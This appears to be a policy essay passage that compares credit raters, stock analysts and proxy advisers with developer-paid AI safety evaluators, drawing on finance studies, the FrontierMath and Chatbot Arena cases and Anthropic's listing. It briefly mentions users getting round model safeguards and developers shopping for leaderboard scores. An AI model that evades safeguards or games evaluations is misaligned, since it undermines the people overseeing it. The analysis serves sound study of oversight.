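In the model, a rater privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad, though its information may be wrong. The issuer pays only for a good report. If the rater gives a good report on an investment that looks bad and the investment later defaults, investors learn that the rater lied and ignore it from then on. The rater therefore inflates its report when the fee is larger than the future profit it would lose if exposed, multiplied by the chance of exposure. That chance is the probability that the investment really is bad, given the rater's information, times the probability that a bad investment defaults.

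Suppose, using invented figures, that a rater who judges an investment to be bad is right 90% of the time, and that a bad investment has a 10% chance of default. If the rater inflates the rating anyway, the chance of exposure is 9%. If exposure would cost $5 million in future profits, the expected penalty is $450,000, so a rater offered a $600,000 fee to inflate the rating does better by lying. If the chance of default rises to 20%, the expected penalty doubles to $900,000, which is more than the fee, and the rater does better by being honest.

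Bolton and colleagues expect ratings to be least accurate in a boom. Defaults are rare then, so a false rating is less likely to be exposed. More investors also take ratings at face value, which lets the issuer charge them more and pay the rater more.

Large clients give a rater more reason to inflate ratings. If a bank would respond to a bad rating by taking nine other deals elsewhere, the rater stands to lose $6 million in fees by being honest. A 9% chance of exposure would deter it from inflating the rating only if the rater had more than about $67 million in future profits to lose. Mortgage raters did depend on a few large clients. In one SEC sample of subprime mortgage deals, 12 arrangers brought 80% of the business.

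The model overstates the effect of reputation in one respect, by assuming that investors can always tell after a default whether the rater lied. In practice a rater can say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody saw the trouble coming. The people who collect the fees may also have left before the penalty arrives. A witness told Levin's subcommittee about a banker who answered a question about a deal's terms with "IBG-YBG", short for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone". The companies did eventually suffer. Shares in Moody's and S&P's parent fell by nearly 70% between January 2007 and January 2009, although the whole stock market also fell heavily.

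### How honest raters can produce inflated ratings

Published ratings can be too high even if every rater is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, assume that raters are right on average but make independent mistakes. An issuer collects several ratings and publishes only the highest, so readers see the one with the most favourable error.

If the raters' errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of two opinions is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the truth, the highest of three is 0.85 above, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above. The standard deviation measures how widely the opinions scatter, and it grows with the complexity of the security. The table uses a standard deviation of a tenth of a rating category for a simple bond and half a category for a complex one, both assumed for illustration.

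| Opinions sought | Average inflation, simple bond | Average inflation, complex security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.06 of a category | 0.28 of a category |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.77 |

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so the payment system alone is a hard way to explain inflation that appeared only in the years before the crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp looked for a more recent trigger. They concluded that securities had become complicated enough for competent raters to disagree, and that this disagreement made it worthwhile for issuers to shop for ratings.

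Readers could correct for rating shopping if they knew how many opinions the issuer had sought, but they rarely knew. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, said in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Paying the rater in advance, whatever it concludes, removes its reason to lie, but the issuer can still hide opinions it doesn't like. The FRONTIER Act's rule against paying compliance auditors according to their results would have the same limitation. Bolton and colleagues find that to prevent such hiding, the issuer would also have to publish every opinion it commissioned. They add that a rater that has already been paid may work less hard.

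Competition, which advocates of licensed verifiers count on, makes it easier in both models for issuers to shop for favorable ratings. Bolton and colleagues find that investors can be better off with one rater than with two, even though two ratings contain more information.

### What happened when the payer changed

The best test of whether the payer affects ratings comes from the 1970s, when Moody's and S&P began charging bond issuers four years apart. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

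The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Moody's ratings of the same bonds serve as a control, so an improving economy can't explain the rise in S&P's ratings. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or had weaker credit, where the issuer had most to gain from a better rating. This makes a conflict of interest a likelier explanation than an innocent one, such as paying clients giving S&P better information. The effect was fairly small, and far too small to turn a junk rating into AAA.

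Studies of structured securities found larger distortions, though without such a clean comparison. For 916 CDOs, Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the share of each CDO that a leading agency rated AAA with the share its own model supported. The agency often adjusted the result upwards. The adjustments were largest where the model had allowed the least AAA, and the CDOs that benefited most were later downgraded more severely. Because of these adjustments and a default standard laxer than the agency's own AAA rule, the average AAA tranche had only the protection appropriate to a BBB. If human judgement had improved on the model here, as it legitimately can, the adjusted ratings should have held up better.

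Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, found that agencies gave higher ratings to issuers that brought them more business, even after controlling for the issuer and for many measures of risk. The difference in ratings was larger for very complex deals and during the credit boom, as both models would predict.

The evidence on competition is more mixed. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, which also charges issuers. Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher corporate ratings that were worse at predicting default. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) argued that Fitch had grown in industries that differed in other ways, and found no effect once they accounted for those differences.

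A competitor with different customers seems to have had the opposite effect. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) studied Egan-Jones, a small agency that charged investors. After Egan-Jones began covering a company, S&P's ratings of that company responded more to its actual credit risk. Xia attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation. Investors who can compare two ratings of the same company are more likely to notice a lenient one. This suggests that a few independent AI evaluators could improve the work of those paid by developers without replacing them.

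### Other explanations for the ratings

The agencies say they made an honest mistake. Nicolas Weill, who ran the team that monitored the mortgage securities Moody's rated, told the crisis commission that in early 2007 Moody's believed they had sufficient protection (Weill 2010, *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*). The agencies had little data on how the newer kinds of risky loan would behave when house prices fell. Many people who earned no fees from the ratings were wrong too, including the chairman of the Federal Reserve, who gave public assurances in 2007 that the subprime trouble would stay contained.

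This explains a good deal, but the agencies also failed to act on what they knew. In July 2006 S&P adopted a model that required 40% more protection for BBB subprime securities, but chose not to apply it to securities it had already rated. Levin's investigators concluded that retesting those securities would probably have led to downgrades and angered clients. One S&P analyst wrote that the agency could have released a new version of the model months earlier if staff hadn't needed to "massage" the figures for risky loans to protect its market share.

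Former Moody's employees told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that managers had to account for every deal the agency failed to win. In October 2007, while Moody's was downgrading CDOs daily, an employee wrote in an internal email that the agency's share of deals had slipped to 94% and asked whether there was "any reason for concern". Such emails show that commercial pressure reached the people who rated the deals, but not how often it changed a rating, because investigators choose the most damaging emails out of millions.

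Another explanation is that investors wanted inflated ratings as much as issuers did. A fund manager whose rules allow only AAA securities can earn more by buying the riskiest securities with that rating. If investors also wanted inflated ratings, changing who pays might not prevent them. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, the investor-paid agency in Xia's study, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. This would suit investors who wanted those returns without holding more capital against the risk. So Egan-Jones may have disciplined S&P while favouring its own customers.

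The issue has recently returned in private credit, which consists of loans that investment funds and similar lenders make outside the public markets. American life insurers hold a lot of these loans, and a better rating reduces the capital an insurer must set aside. Many of the ratings are issued in letters that the public never sees. Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners compared some of these ratings with their own assessments and found the private ones between two and three notches higher on average. The association later took the report off its website. In November 2025 the chairman of UBS, Colm Kelleher, compared insurers' use of small rating agencies with the rating practices that preceded the subprime crisis. The staff may have been too strict, and only defaults will show who was right, but the case again combines regulators' reliance on ratings, complex assets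 and judgments the public can't see.

The best argument for issuer-pays is the record of corporate bond ratings. Companies paid for those ratings too, and low-rated companies defaulted far more often than high-rated ones through the crisis. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) notes that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, lower grades defaulted more over ten years. It concludes that issuer-pays gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. But a rater can rank securities correctly and still grade all of them too high, which matters a great deal to an investor who is allowed to buy only AAA securities.

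Corporate bonds differed from mortgage securities in other ways that fit the theory. Thousands of companies buy ratings, so few are important to an agency. Their accounts are public, analysts can compare them with decades of earlier defaults, and some company defaults nearly every month. Under these conditions, issuer payment seems to move ratings a little, as it did at S&P in the 1970s. I think most of the mortgage disaster came from issuer payment combined with a few powerful clients, poor data and a boom that hid mistakes. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because almost no investor-paid agency rated the same securities.

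### What to expect from evaluators that AI developers pay

Verification of the kind the FRONTIER Act proposes resembles mortgage ratings more than corporate ones.

| Condition | Mortgage securities | Company bonds | Developer-paid AI verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | About a dozen large arrangers | Thousands of companies | A handful of developers |
| Difficulty of judging | High, with little relevant data | Moderate, with decades of data | High, with no settled method |
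| Visible failures | Rare until 2007 | Regular | Frequent for small faults, rare for catastrophes |
| Benefit attached by law | Large | Large | Small so far |

The last two rows give some grounds for optimism. Once a model is public, anyone can probe it, and users often find a way round its safeguards within days, so a verifier that had vouched for them would soon be embarrassed. No such check exists for models used only inside the developer, or for hidden faults that appear only in unusual conditions. A favourable verdict on AI also has fewer legal consequences than a AAA rating did, though a liability shield like the one in California's failed SB 813 would change that. And a verifier's written report gives critics more to examine than a letter grade does.

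The ratings record suggests that an evaluator the developer chooses and pays will reach milder conclusions than an unpaid one with the same access to the same model. The difference should be small for things outsiders can soon test, such as resistance to known attacks. It should be larger for judgements about misalignment or internal use, and for developers that provide a large share of the evaluator's income. If paid and unpaid evaluators are equally strict about misalignment and internal use, the comparison with mortgage ratings does not hold.

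### OpenAI and FrontierMath

One early case involved a test of ability rather than safety. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. That same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

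OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom hadn't known that OpenAI would get their work.

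Epoch then acted unlike a captured evaluator by publishing an unflattering score for its funder, OpenAI. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran the test itself and reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI had announced. The gap didn't prove that OpenAI had exaggerated, because the released model differed from the announced one, and OpenAI had used more computing power and an earlier set of problems.

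Epoch has since disclosed OpenAI's ownership and access, and it withholds some problems from OpenAI to check for an unfair advantage. In January 2026 it reported that, in the hardest tier, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved a larger share of the withheld problems than of those OpenAI had seen, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce.

Here the payer influenced what readers knew about the test, but there is no good evidence that it influenced the score. The case is only a weak test of the prediction, because a mathematics problem has a right answer. Epoch had much less room to be lenient than a verifier would have in judging whether a company's precautions were adequate.

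### Shopping on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper's contributors included staff of Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

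The developers weren't paying for a favourable ranking, and the visitors who voted had no reason to favour any of them, so the case is close to the pure form of Skreta and Veldkamp's model. If 27 versions were equally good, the luckiest would on average score about two standard deviations too high, or 20 points if the chance error on each score had a standard deviation of ten points. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, and the copies scored 17 points apart.

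The 27 versions weren't identical, however, and a company that tries many designs and releases the best one gets a better product as well as a score raised by luck. The Arena's operators replied that their policy on private testing was public, and that new votes after a model's release gradually remove any luck from its score. That is a reasonable defence of the long-run ranking, but it does less for readers who rely on the score announced at launch, when most of the press coverage appears.

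Publishing a score for the wrong product is harder to defend. An experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, took second place on the Arena in April 2025, but the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. The Arena said Meta hadn't followed the Arena's policy as intended, and tightened the rules.

The Arena's finances have since changed much as the rating agencies' did in the 1970s. It began as an academic project, but in September 2025 it started selling evaluations to companies, including developers it ranks. By January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion. There is no evidence that a customer has received a better rank, and the votes still come from the public. But the operators decide which votes to filter out, how often each model appears and what private testing to allow, and they now have a commercial reason to care what developers think of those decisions.

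### Data that would settle the question

The Arena's change of business model would allow a study like the one Jiang and colleagues did on S&P. A researcher could compare the Arena's rankings before and after September 2025 with those of a leaderboard that takes no money from developers, and see whether paying customers rose relative to the others. The Arena would have to provide a list of its customers.

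For safety verdicts, the most useful evidence would be pairs of reviews in which a paid and an unpaid evaluator examined the same model with the same access. Suppose evaluators grade models on a scale, and the difference between two grades for the same model has a standard deviation of one step. Reliably detecting a bias of half a step would take about 30 pairs, and a bias of a fifth of a step, comparable to the one at S&P, about 200. There are so few leading developers that a modest bias could go unnoticed for years.

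Pairs of published reviews would also miss any shopping, because developers might never publish the unfavourable reports. Researchers would need a register in which developers recorded each evaluation when they commissioned it, along with the fee and whether they later published the result. Evaluators could also report there what share of their income came from their largest client. The office that licenses verifiers under the FRONTIER Act could collect most of this information from the first licence onwards.

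## Does the judged company's favour shape the verdict? Stock analysts

Unlike rating agencies, sell-side analysts don't bill the companies they judge, so if their verdicts also favour those companies, fees can't be the only cause. That makes analysts a closer comparison for groups like METR, which take no payment from AI developers but need their cooperation.

### How brokers pay for research

A large fund manager usually pays for a broker's research by sending the broker some of its share trades, on which the broker earns a commission. If a pension fund trades 10 million shares a year through a broker at three cents a share, when the trading alone would cost one cent, the extra $200,000 pays for research, phone calls with the analyst and introductions to companies. Brokers also subsidise research from other business, including investment banking (Kelly and Ljungqvist, 2009, *Testing Asymmetric-Information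 Asset Pricing Models*).

Commissions reward trading more than accuracy. A "buy" recommendation can interest any client with cash, while a "sell" mostly interests clients who already own the shares. Analysts therefore have some reason to prefer good news even if the company does nothing to influence them.

The company's managers also choose which banks will sell its next issue of shares or bonds, often for fees far larger than a research budget. They decide which analysts get a meeting and whether to spend a day visiting a broker's clients. None of this guarantees a particular verdict, but an analyst who writes "sell" knows that those managers will read it.

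Concern for reputation can restrain analysts only weakly, as it did rating agencies. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, notes that outsiders often can't tell afterwards whether an intermediary failed. A "buy" rating on a share that then falls could reflect flattery, poor work or bad luck.

### What investors lose when an analyst leaves

It's hard to measure whether analysts' research helps investors, because analysts tend to drop companies that are about to do badly. Kelly and Ljungqvist avoided this problem by studying 43 American brokers that closed their research departments between 2000 and early 2008. The closures ended coverage 4,429 times, for reasons unrelated to the companies covered. On the day coverage ended, the affected shares fell by an average of 0.45% to 1.12%, depending on the benchmark, and they hadn't recovered a month later. Small investors sold, while institutions,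 which can more easily do their own research, bought.

Kelly and Ljungqvist explain the fall with a model in which investors demand a discount for holding a risky share, proportional to the variance of its future value given what they know. Suppose the future value has a standard deviation of $20, and an analyst's estimate of it has an error with the same standard deviation. Reading the estimate halves the variance, from 400 to 200. If the discount is $2 with the analyst, it would be $4 without, provided nobody replaced the lost research.

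In practice some investors pay to replace the lost research, and the rest watch the price to guess what those investors learned. They can only partly guess it, because a price may rise on good research or because few people are selling. The published version, Kelly and Ljungqvist (2012), used three natural experiments and again found that prices fell, and fell further where the lost research had been more precise.

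Even a biased analyst can be useful. If someone always forecasts profits 5% too high, a reader who knows it can correct for it. The bias does harm when it varies in ways readers can't see, or when they don't know to correct for it.

### Optimism at the underwriter and in careers

*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Analysts at the underwriters (the banks that sold the new shares) could not comment until a "quiet period" ended. In the following month, lead underwriters' analysts issued 50% more buy recommendations on these companies than other brokers' analysts did.

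Over the next year, the shares that underwriters' analysts recommended trailed those that other brokers recommended by about 18 percentage points. This suggests that their recommendations did not reflect better knowledge, even though underwriters examine their clients closely before a listing.

An analyst who favours the bank's own clients may be sincere. A company tends to choose the bank that thinks most highly of it, so the chosen bank's analyst may believe the advice and be wrong, much like the agency that gives the most favourable rating when an issuer shops around. Michaely and Womack compared each bank's advice on its own clients with its advice on other banks' clients, and at 12 of 14 banks the advice on other banks' clients did better. This shows that underwriters weren't just bad at picking shares, but it doesn't rule out sincere overconfidence about the clients who had chosen them.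 Investors who followed the advice lost money whether or not it was sincere.

Analysts' careers gave them another reason to be optimistic. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokers from 1983 to 2000. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. But among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus also had better career outcomes. Optimism mattered more and accuracy less when analysts covered companies their own employer had underwritten, and during the boom of the late 1990s.

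It is less certain that companies rewarded all this. In *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2006) examined 16,625 American share and bond issues and found no evidence that an analyst's aggressive recommendations made the analyst's bank more likely to win the business. Earlier dealings between the bank and the company mattered most. Banks may have overestimated how much business flattery would win them. Or, because almost every analyst was already saying "buy", another "buy" may not have helped a bank win a client, even if a "sell" could have lost it one.

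### Access to managers

For *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (2015), Brown, Call, Clement and colleagues surveyed 365 analysts, about a tenth of those they approached, and interviewed 18 analysts. Respondents found private conversations with managers more useful for forecasts and recommendations than their own primary research or the company's recent financial reports. 44% said that bringing in underwriting business or trading commissions was very important to their pay, long after a 2003 settlement with regulators had tried to separate research from banking.

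Analysts in the survey also said that a forecast well below the consensus often raised their credibility with investors. So they have an audience for independent work, but company managers control one of the best inputs to it.

A change in American law allows a better test of what managers gave in return for favourable coverage. In October 2000 the SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure (Reg FD) barred companies from telling selected analysts important facts before the public. Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, found that before the rule, analysts became more accurate after issuing favourable recommendations, relative to less favourable colleagues, as one would expect if managers were passing them information. The pattern disappeared after the rule.

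Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010), in *Sell-Side School Ties*, studied analysts who had attended the same university as a senior manager of a company they covered. Before Reg FD, these analysts' recommendations earned investors about 9% a year more than those of analysts without such a tie. Afterwards, the difference almost disappeared. In Britain, where the rules on selective disclosure didn't change in the same way, the advantage persisted. This makes it unlikely that something other than Reg FD, such as the end of the technology boom, explains the American result.

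The rule removed much of the secret information but not the favouritism. Managers may still meet analysts privately if they reveal nothing important, and more than a decade after the rule, Brown and colleagues found that analysts valued these conversations. In *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, Mayew (2008) found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to get to ask a question on the calls where companies discuss their results.

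### Which readers correct for the bias

In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) used New York Stock Exchange trading records to see how investors responded to analysts' recommendations. They treated large trades as coming mostly from institutions and small ones mostly from individuals.

| Analyst's recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
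| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | No reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No reaction |

Large traders treated every recommendation as one step less favourable than its wording, and discounted it further when the analyst worked for the underwriter. Small traders took the wording literally. Trade size is an imperfect measure of who is trading, since an institution can split a large order into small ones. But such splitting would make the two groups look more alike, so the real difference may be larger.

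The bias therefore did the most harm to the people who most needed an interpreter. Professional investors could tolerate it, so the readers with the most influence over brokers had little reason to demand plainer language.

### When competition helps

More competition seems to have made analysts less biased. *Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) tested this using mergers between brokers. When two merging firms each have an analyst covering the same oil company, the new firm usually lets one go. Companies that both firms had covered therefore tended to lose an analyst, and in the next year the remaining forecasts for them became more optimistic relative to those for comparable companies. The effect was larger for companies that few analysts had covered before the merger.

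A plausible reason is that one independent analyst makes it harder for the rest to flatter. Managers can't win over everybody, and an inflated forecast looks worse beside an accurate one. *Does Competition Induce Hardworking or Herding?* suggests two further, opposing effects of having fewer rivals. Analysts may work less hard, which would make their forecasts worse, but they may also feel less need to copy each other, which would make the forecasts better because copied forecasts add little information.

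The ratings evidence seemed to suggest the opposite, since Fitch's growth may have made ratings milder and less informative. One explanation is that investors can choose which analyst to follow, whereas the issuer chooses its rating agency.

Suppose a company has a serious fault, and each intermediary independently has a 30% chance of being strict enough to report it. If readers can see every report, they have a 30% chance of learning about the fault with one intermediary and an 83% chance with five. Now suppose the company knows which intermediaries are strict and publishes only one report. It can find a lenient one among the five unless all are strict, so the chance that readers learn about the fault falls to about 0.2%.

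Analysts themselves sometimes compete to be chosen by the company they judge. In 2010 the retailer Toys "R" Us planned to list its shares and invited banks to compete for the work. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers, found that ten of them had used their analysts to seek the business and had offered favourable coverage, and in 2014 it fined them a total of $43.5 million. The listing never took place. This is a single case, but it happened in the same profession where Hong and Kacperczyk found that competition reduced bias.

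Egan-Jones, which investors paid, also fits the explanation, since S&P's ratings became more responsive to risk after Egan-Jones arrived. S&P's entry into rating insurance companies, a market A.M. Best had dominated, is harder to explain. *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) found that S&P required higher standards than A.M. Best for a similar grade. The insurers that sought a second rating from S&P tended to be the stronger ones within their existing grade.

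These insurers chose their rating agency, and some chose S&P because it was strict and a good grade from it would set them apart. That works only if readers know which agency is strict. The explanation should therefore say that competition for the judged company's business does harm when readers can't tell a strict verdict from a lenient one. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would apparently choose among verifiers whose strictness nobody yet knows, so adding verifiers could make verdicts more lenient at first. Adding evaluators that publish regardless of what the developer thinks of them should make verdicts stricter.

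### Companies nobody covers

Readers can choose only among the analysts who cover a company. Brokers earn commissions on trading, so they prefer to cover companies whose shares trade heavily, and many small companies have one analyst or none. Hong, Lim and Stein (2000), in *Bad News Travels Slowly*, found that the share prices of companies with few analysts took longer to absorb news, especially bad news. Managers publicise good news themselves, so investors depend more on analysts for bad news.

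Analysts may also stop covering a company because they think poorly of it. According to research that Kelly and Ljungqvist cite, analysts who drop a company by choice usually do so to avoid issuing a "sell" rating that might upset a banking client or lead management to cut off their access. Suppose ten analysts cover a company, and their honest views are four buys, three holds and three sells. If the three who would say "sell" drop coverage, the share of buys rises from 40% to 57% and no sells remain, though nobody has published anything untrue.

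From January 2018, a package of European financial rules called MiFID II required fund managers to pay for research separately from trading. *Should Information Be Sold Separately?* (Guo and Mota, 2021) found that analyst coverage fell afterwards, mainly for large companies, which had plenty, although many people had expected small companies to lose what little they had. Less accurate analysts tended to leave, and the remaining research improved. *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* (Fang, Hope, Huang and colleagues, 2020) also found fewer analysts and better forecasts, along with more research by investors' own staff.

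Hong and Kacperczyk found more bias when mergers reduced the number of analysts, whereas work improved as numbers fell under MiFID II. These results don't necessarily conflict. The mergers didn't change who paid analysts, but MiFID II made investors decide which research was worth buying. It also mostly removed analysts from companies that had many, where Hong and Kacperczyk had found that losing one mattered least. And the results measure slightly different things, because accuracy isn't quite the same as freedom from bias.

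Lawmakers reversed the rule anyway, partly because they worried about small companies and about Europe's appeal as a place to list. The EU first relaxed it for companies worth less than €1 billion, then agreed that from June 2026 fund managers could again combine the payments for companies of any size. Britain had already done so in August 2024.

Companies that no analyst covers can also pay for coverage, which brings back the issuer-pays model. Kirk (2011), in *Can Companies Buy Credible Analyst Research?*, found that investors responded to these paid reports and that the companies later attracted more institutional shareholders and more analysts they weren't paying. Paid research may be much better than none for such companies.

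### What to expect from AI evaluators that need access

If AI evaluators behave like stock analysts, an evaluator that relies on a developer for access should judge it more mildly than one that could do the same work without that access, even if neither takes a fee. The effect should be strongest where the developer can refuse access next time and the evaluator can't get the material elsewhere. It should be weak for open-weight models, which evaluators can test without permission. Researchers could compare the wording one evaluator uses for similar results on open and closed models. They could also repeat Chen and Matsumoto's test by checking whether developers give the earliest access to evaluators whose last report was favourable.

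There is already some evidence against this prediction. METR called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate in the spring but still got to review the August report. If harsh reviewers generally keep their access, the comparison with analysts fails on this point.

Evaluators may also withhold criticism. An evaluator with doubts about a model could leave out a section, call the results preliminary or say it is too busy to test the next one. The published reviews would then be more favourable than the evaluators' real opinions, as with the three missing sells. This requires evaluators to have some freedom over what they finish and publish, and developers to care about the result. Comparing the evaluations that outside groups began with those they released would show whether it happens. If adverse findings reach the public as often as favourable ones, evaluators aren't withholding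 criticism in this way.

Evaluators will probably also crowd around famous developers. METR's model evaluations already concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic. Some crowding makes sense because the strongest models can do the most harm, which is a better reason than the trading volume that brokers follow. It becomes a problem when a little-known developer's model reaches the abilities that alarmed people a year earlier and nobody examines it. If evaluators promptly turn to such developers, the prediction of crowding is wrong. Hong and Kacperczyk's result suggests that donors would do the most good by funding evaluators for developers that have only one or two, since an extra evaluator should reduce bias more there than at a developer with ten.

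General readers will be slower than specialists to see through cautious wording. A security researcher who reads that testers "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability will ask how long they looked, while a journalist on a deadline may report that the model is safe.

### Anthropic's first analysts

Stock analysts have been able to judge a leading AI developer directly since 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Anthropic (2026) named 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the banks earned more than $500 million in fees. Anthropic also asked some banks to keep core deal staff away from rivals such as OpenAI for six months, which bankers and lawyers called rare. A company that can ask for this has a lot of influence over the banks whose analysts will cover it.

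Those analysts have had little time to publish. FINRA's rules make underwriters wait at least ten days after a listing, a period that ended on 28 November, and banks customarily wait 25 days, which runs until about 14 December. No known rating from an underwriter's analyst had appeared by 5 December. *Wall Street calls Anthropic 'a steal' and 'generational opportunity'* (Chittum, 2026) reports, however, that a Goldman forecast was circulating, with revenue of about $52 billion for 2026 and $136 billion for 2027.

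Brokers outside the deal didn't have to wait. New Street Research rated the shares a buy before they began trading (Baystreet.ca, *Anthropic's Stock Receives Buy Rating Ahead Of IPO*), and Needham followed on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). Oppenheimer was also positive by 24 November, when the shares first fell below the $83 Anthropic had sold them for (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). The table gives the reasons of four of the brokers, as quoted in *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (Chittum and MarketWatch, 2026).

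| Broker | Start of coverage | Rating and target | Reasons quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needham | 19 November | Buy, $150 | Demand for coding agents, record growth |
| Wedbush | 23 November | Buy, $120 | A vast market, with adoption still early |
| Canaccord Genuity | 24 November | Buy, $135 | Could become a leading business technology company |
| Baird | Week of 30 November | Buy, 13% above the share price | Popularity with businesses, rapid adoption of new models |

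By 1 December, at least a dozen analysts rated Anthropic a buy, three were neutral and none said sell. The open scepticism came from fund managers, who don't need Anthropic's goodwill. Ken Mahoney of Mahoney Asset Management told Chittum that too much about the company remained unknown.

None of the brokers identified above had worked on the listing, so they seem to have been optimistic without earning a fee from it. They may hope for a role in Anthropic's next share sale or in OpenAI's listing, which could come in 2027. But their optimism may also be justified. The shares had risen from about $82 on 24 November to about $110 a week later, so clients who followed the early advice had done well.

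The underwriters' ratings will allow a version of Michaely and Womack's test, though one company is too small a sample to settle much. Suppose the fifteen ratings all came from outsiders and all 22 underwriters start with a buy rating. Even if underwriting made no difference, the three neutral ratings would all fall among the outsiders about 6% of the time. Price targets would be more informative, because they can differ even when every analyst rates the stock a buy.

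The passages the press has quoted from the analysts' notes don't draw on Anthropic's system cards or risk reports, but the full notes go to clients, and some may discuss them. Anthropic itself devoted one of the eleven chapters in its video for investors to "Frontier and safety research", and warned in its stock-market filing that it might soon reach its threshold for automated research.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Wedbush's Ygal Arounian treated the news as a question about revenue, in the quoted note that came closest to discussing safety. Arounian expected no "material impacts" unless the delay grew, and thought investors already allowed for short delays, given Anthropic's record. That focus is reasonable for shareholders, because revenue rises by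 about 12% in six weeks at the growth rate Goldman forecast, and some of that growth may depend on the next model. But readers can't learn from the note whether the delay was long enough to make the model safe.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which obliged many funds to buy the shares, and traders were also expecting a cybersecurity announcement. An analyst's note that put odds on such a delay beforehand would be better evidence that analysts were using safety disclosures. They had three months to write one after the August risk report, which gave misalignment a higher rating.

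## Does it help when the readers pay? Proxy advisers

Rating agencies depend on fees from the companies they judge, and stock analysts depend on those companies' goodwill. Proxy advisers depend much less on either, because investors pay them to recommend how to vote at shareholder meetings and they can do most of that work from public filings. If dependence on the judged company were the only thing that distorted an intermediary's judgments, proxy advisers should do better than the other two professions.

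### Why funds buy advice

A shareholder who doesn't attend a company's annual meeting can vote by proxy, authorising someone else to cast the vote. Large investors vote this way on directors, executive pay, mergers and proposals from other shareholders. Vanguard, one of the largest fund managers, reported voting on 184,521 items at 13,490 companies in 2022, an average of more than 500 items a day.

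A fund rarely earns back what it spends on studying each ballot item. A fund that owns 0.5% of a $10 billion company would gain $50,000 if the right decision raised the company's value by 0.1%. If its votes had a 1% chance of deciding the result, the research would be worth $500 to the fund. The other shareholders would get 99.5% of the benefit without paying for any of the research.

American funds can't simply ignore the ballot, though. Pension managers have had a legal duty since 1974 to vote in their members' interests. In 2003 the SEC required investment advisers to adopt written voting policies and mutual funds to disclose their votes. *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, 2013) explains that the SEC also let funds meet their obligations by following an independent third party's policy. Buying advice became the cheapest way to comply.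 The Mercatus Center's *How Proxy Advisory Services Became So Powerful* argues that the advisers built their businesses largely on this demand. If so, it is another case of official reliance.

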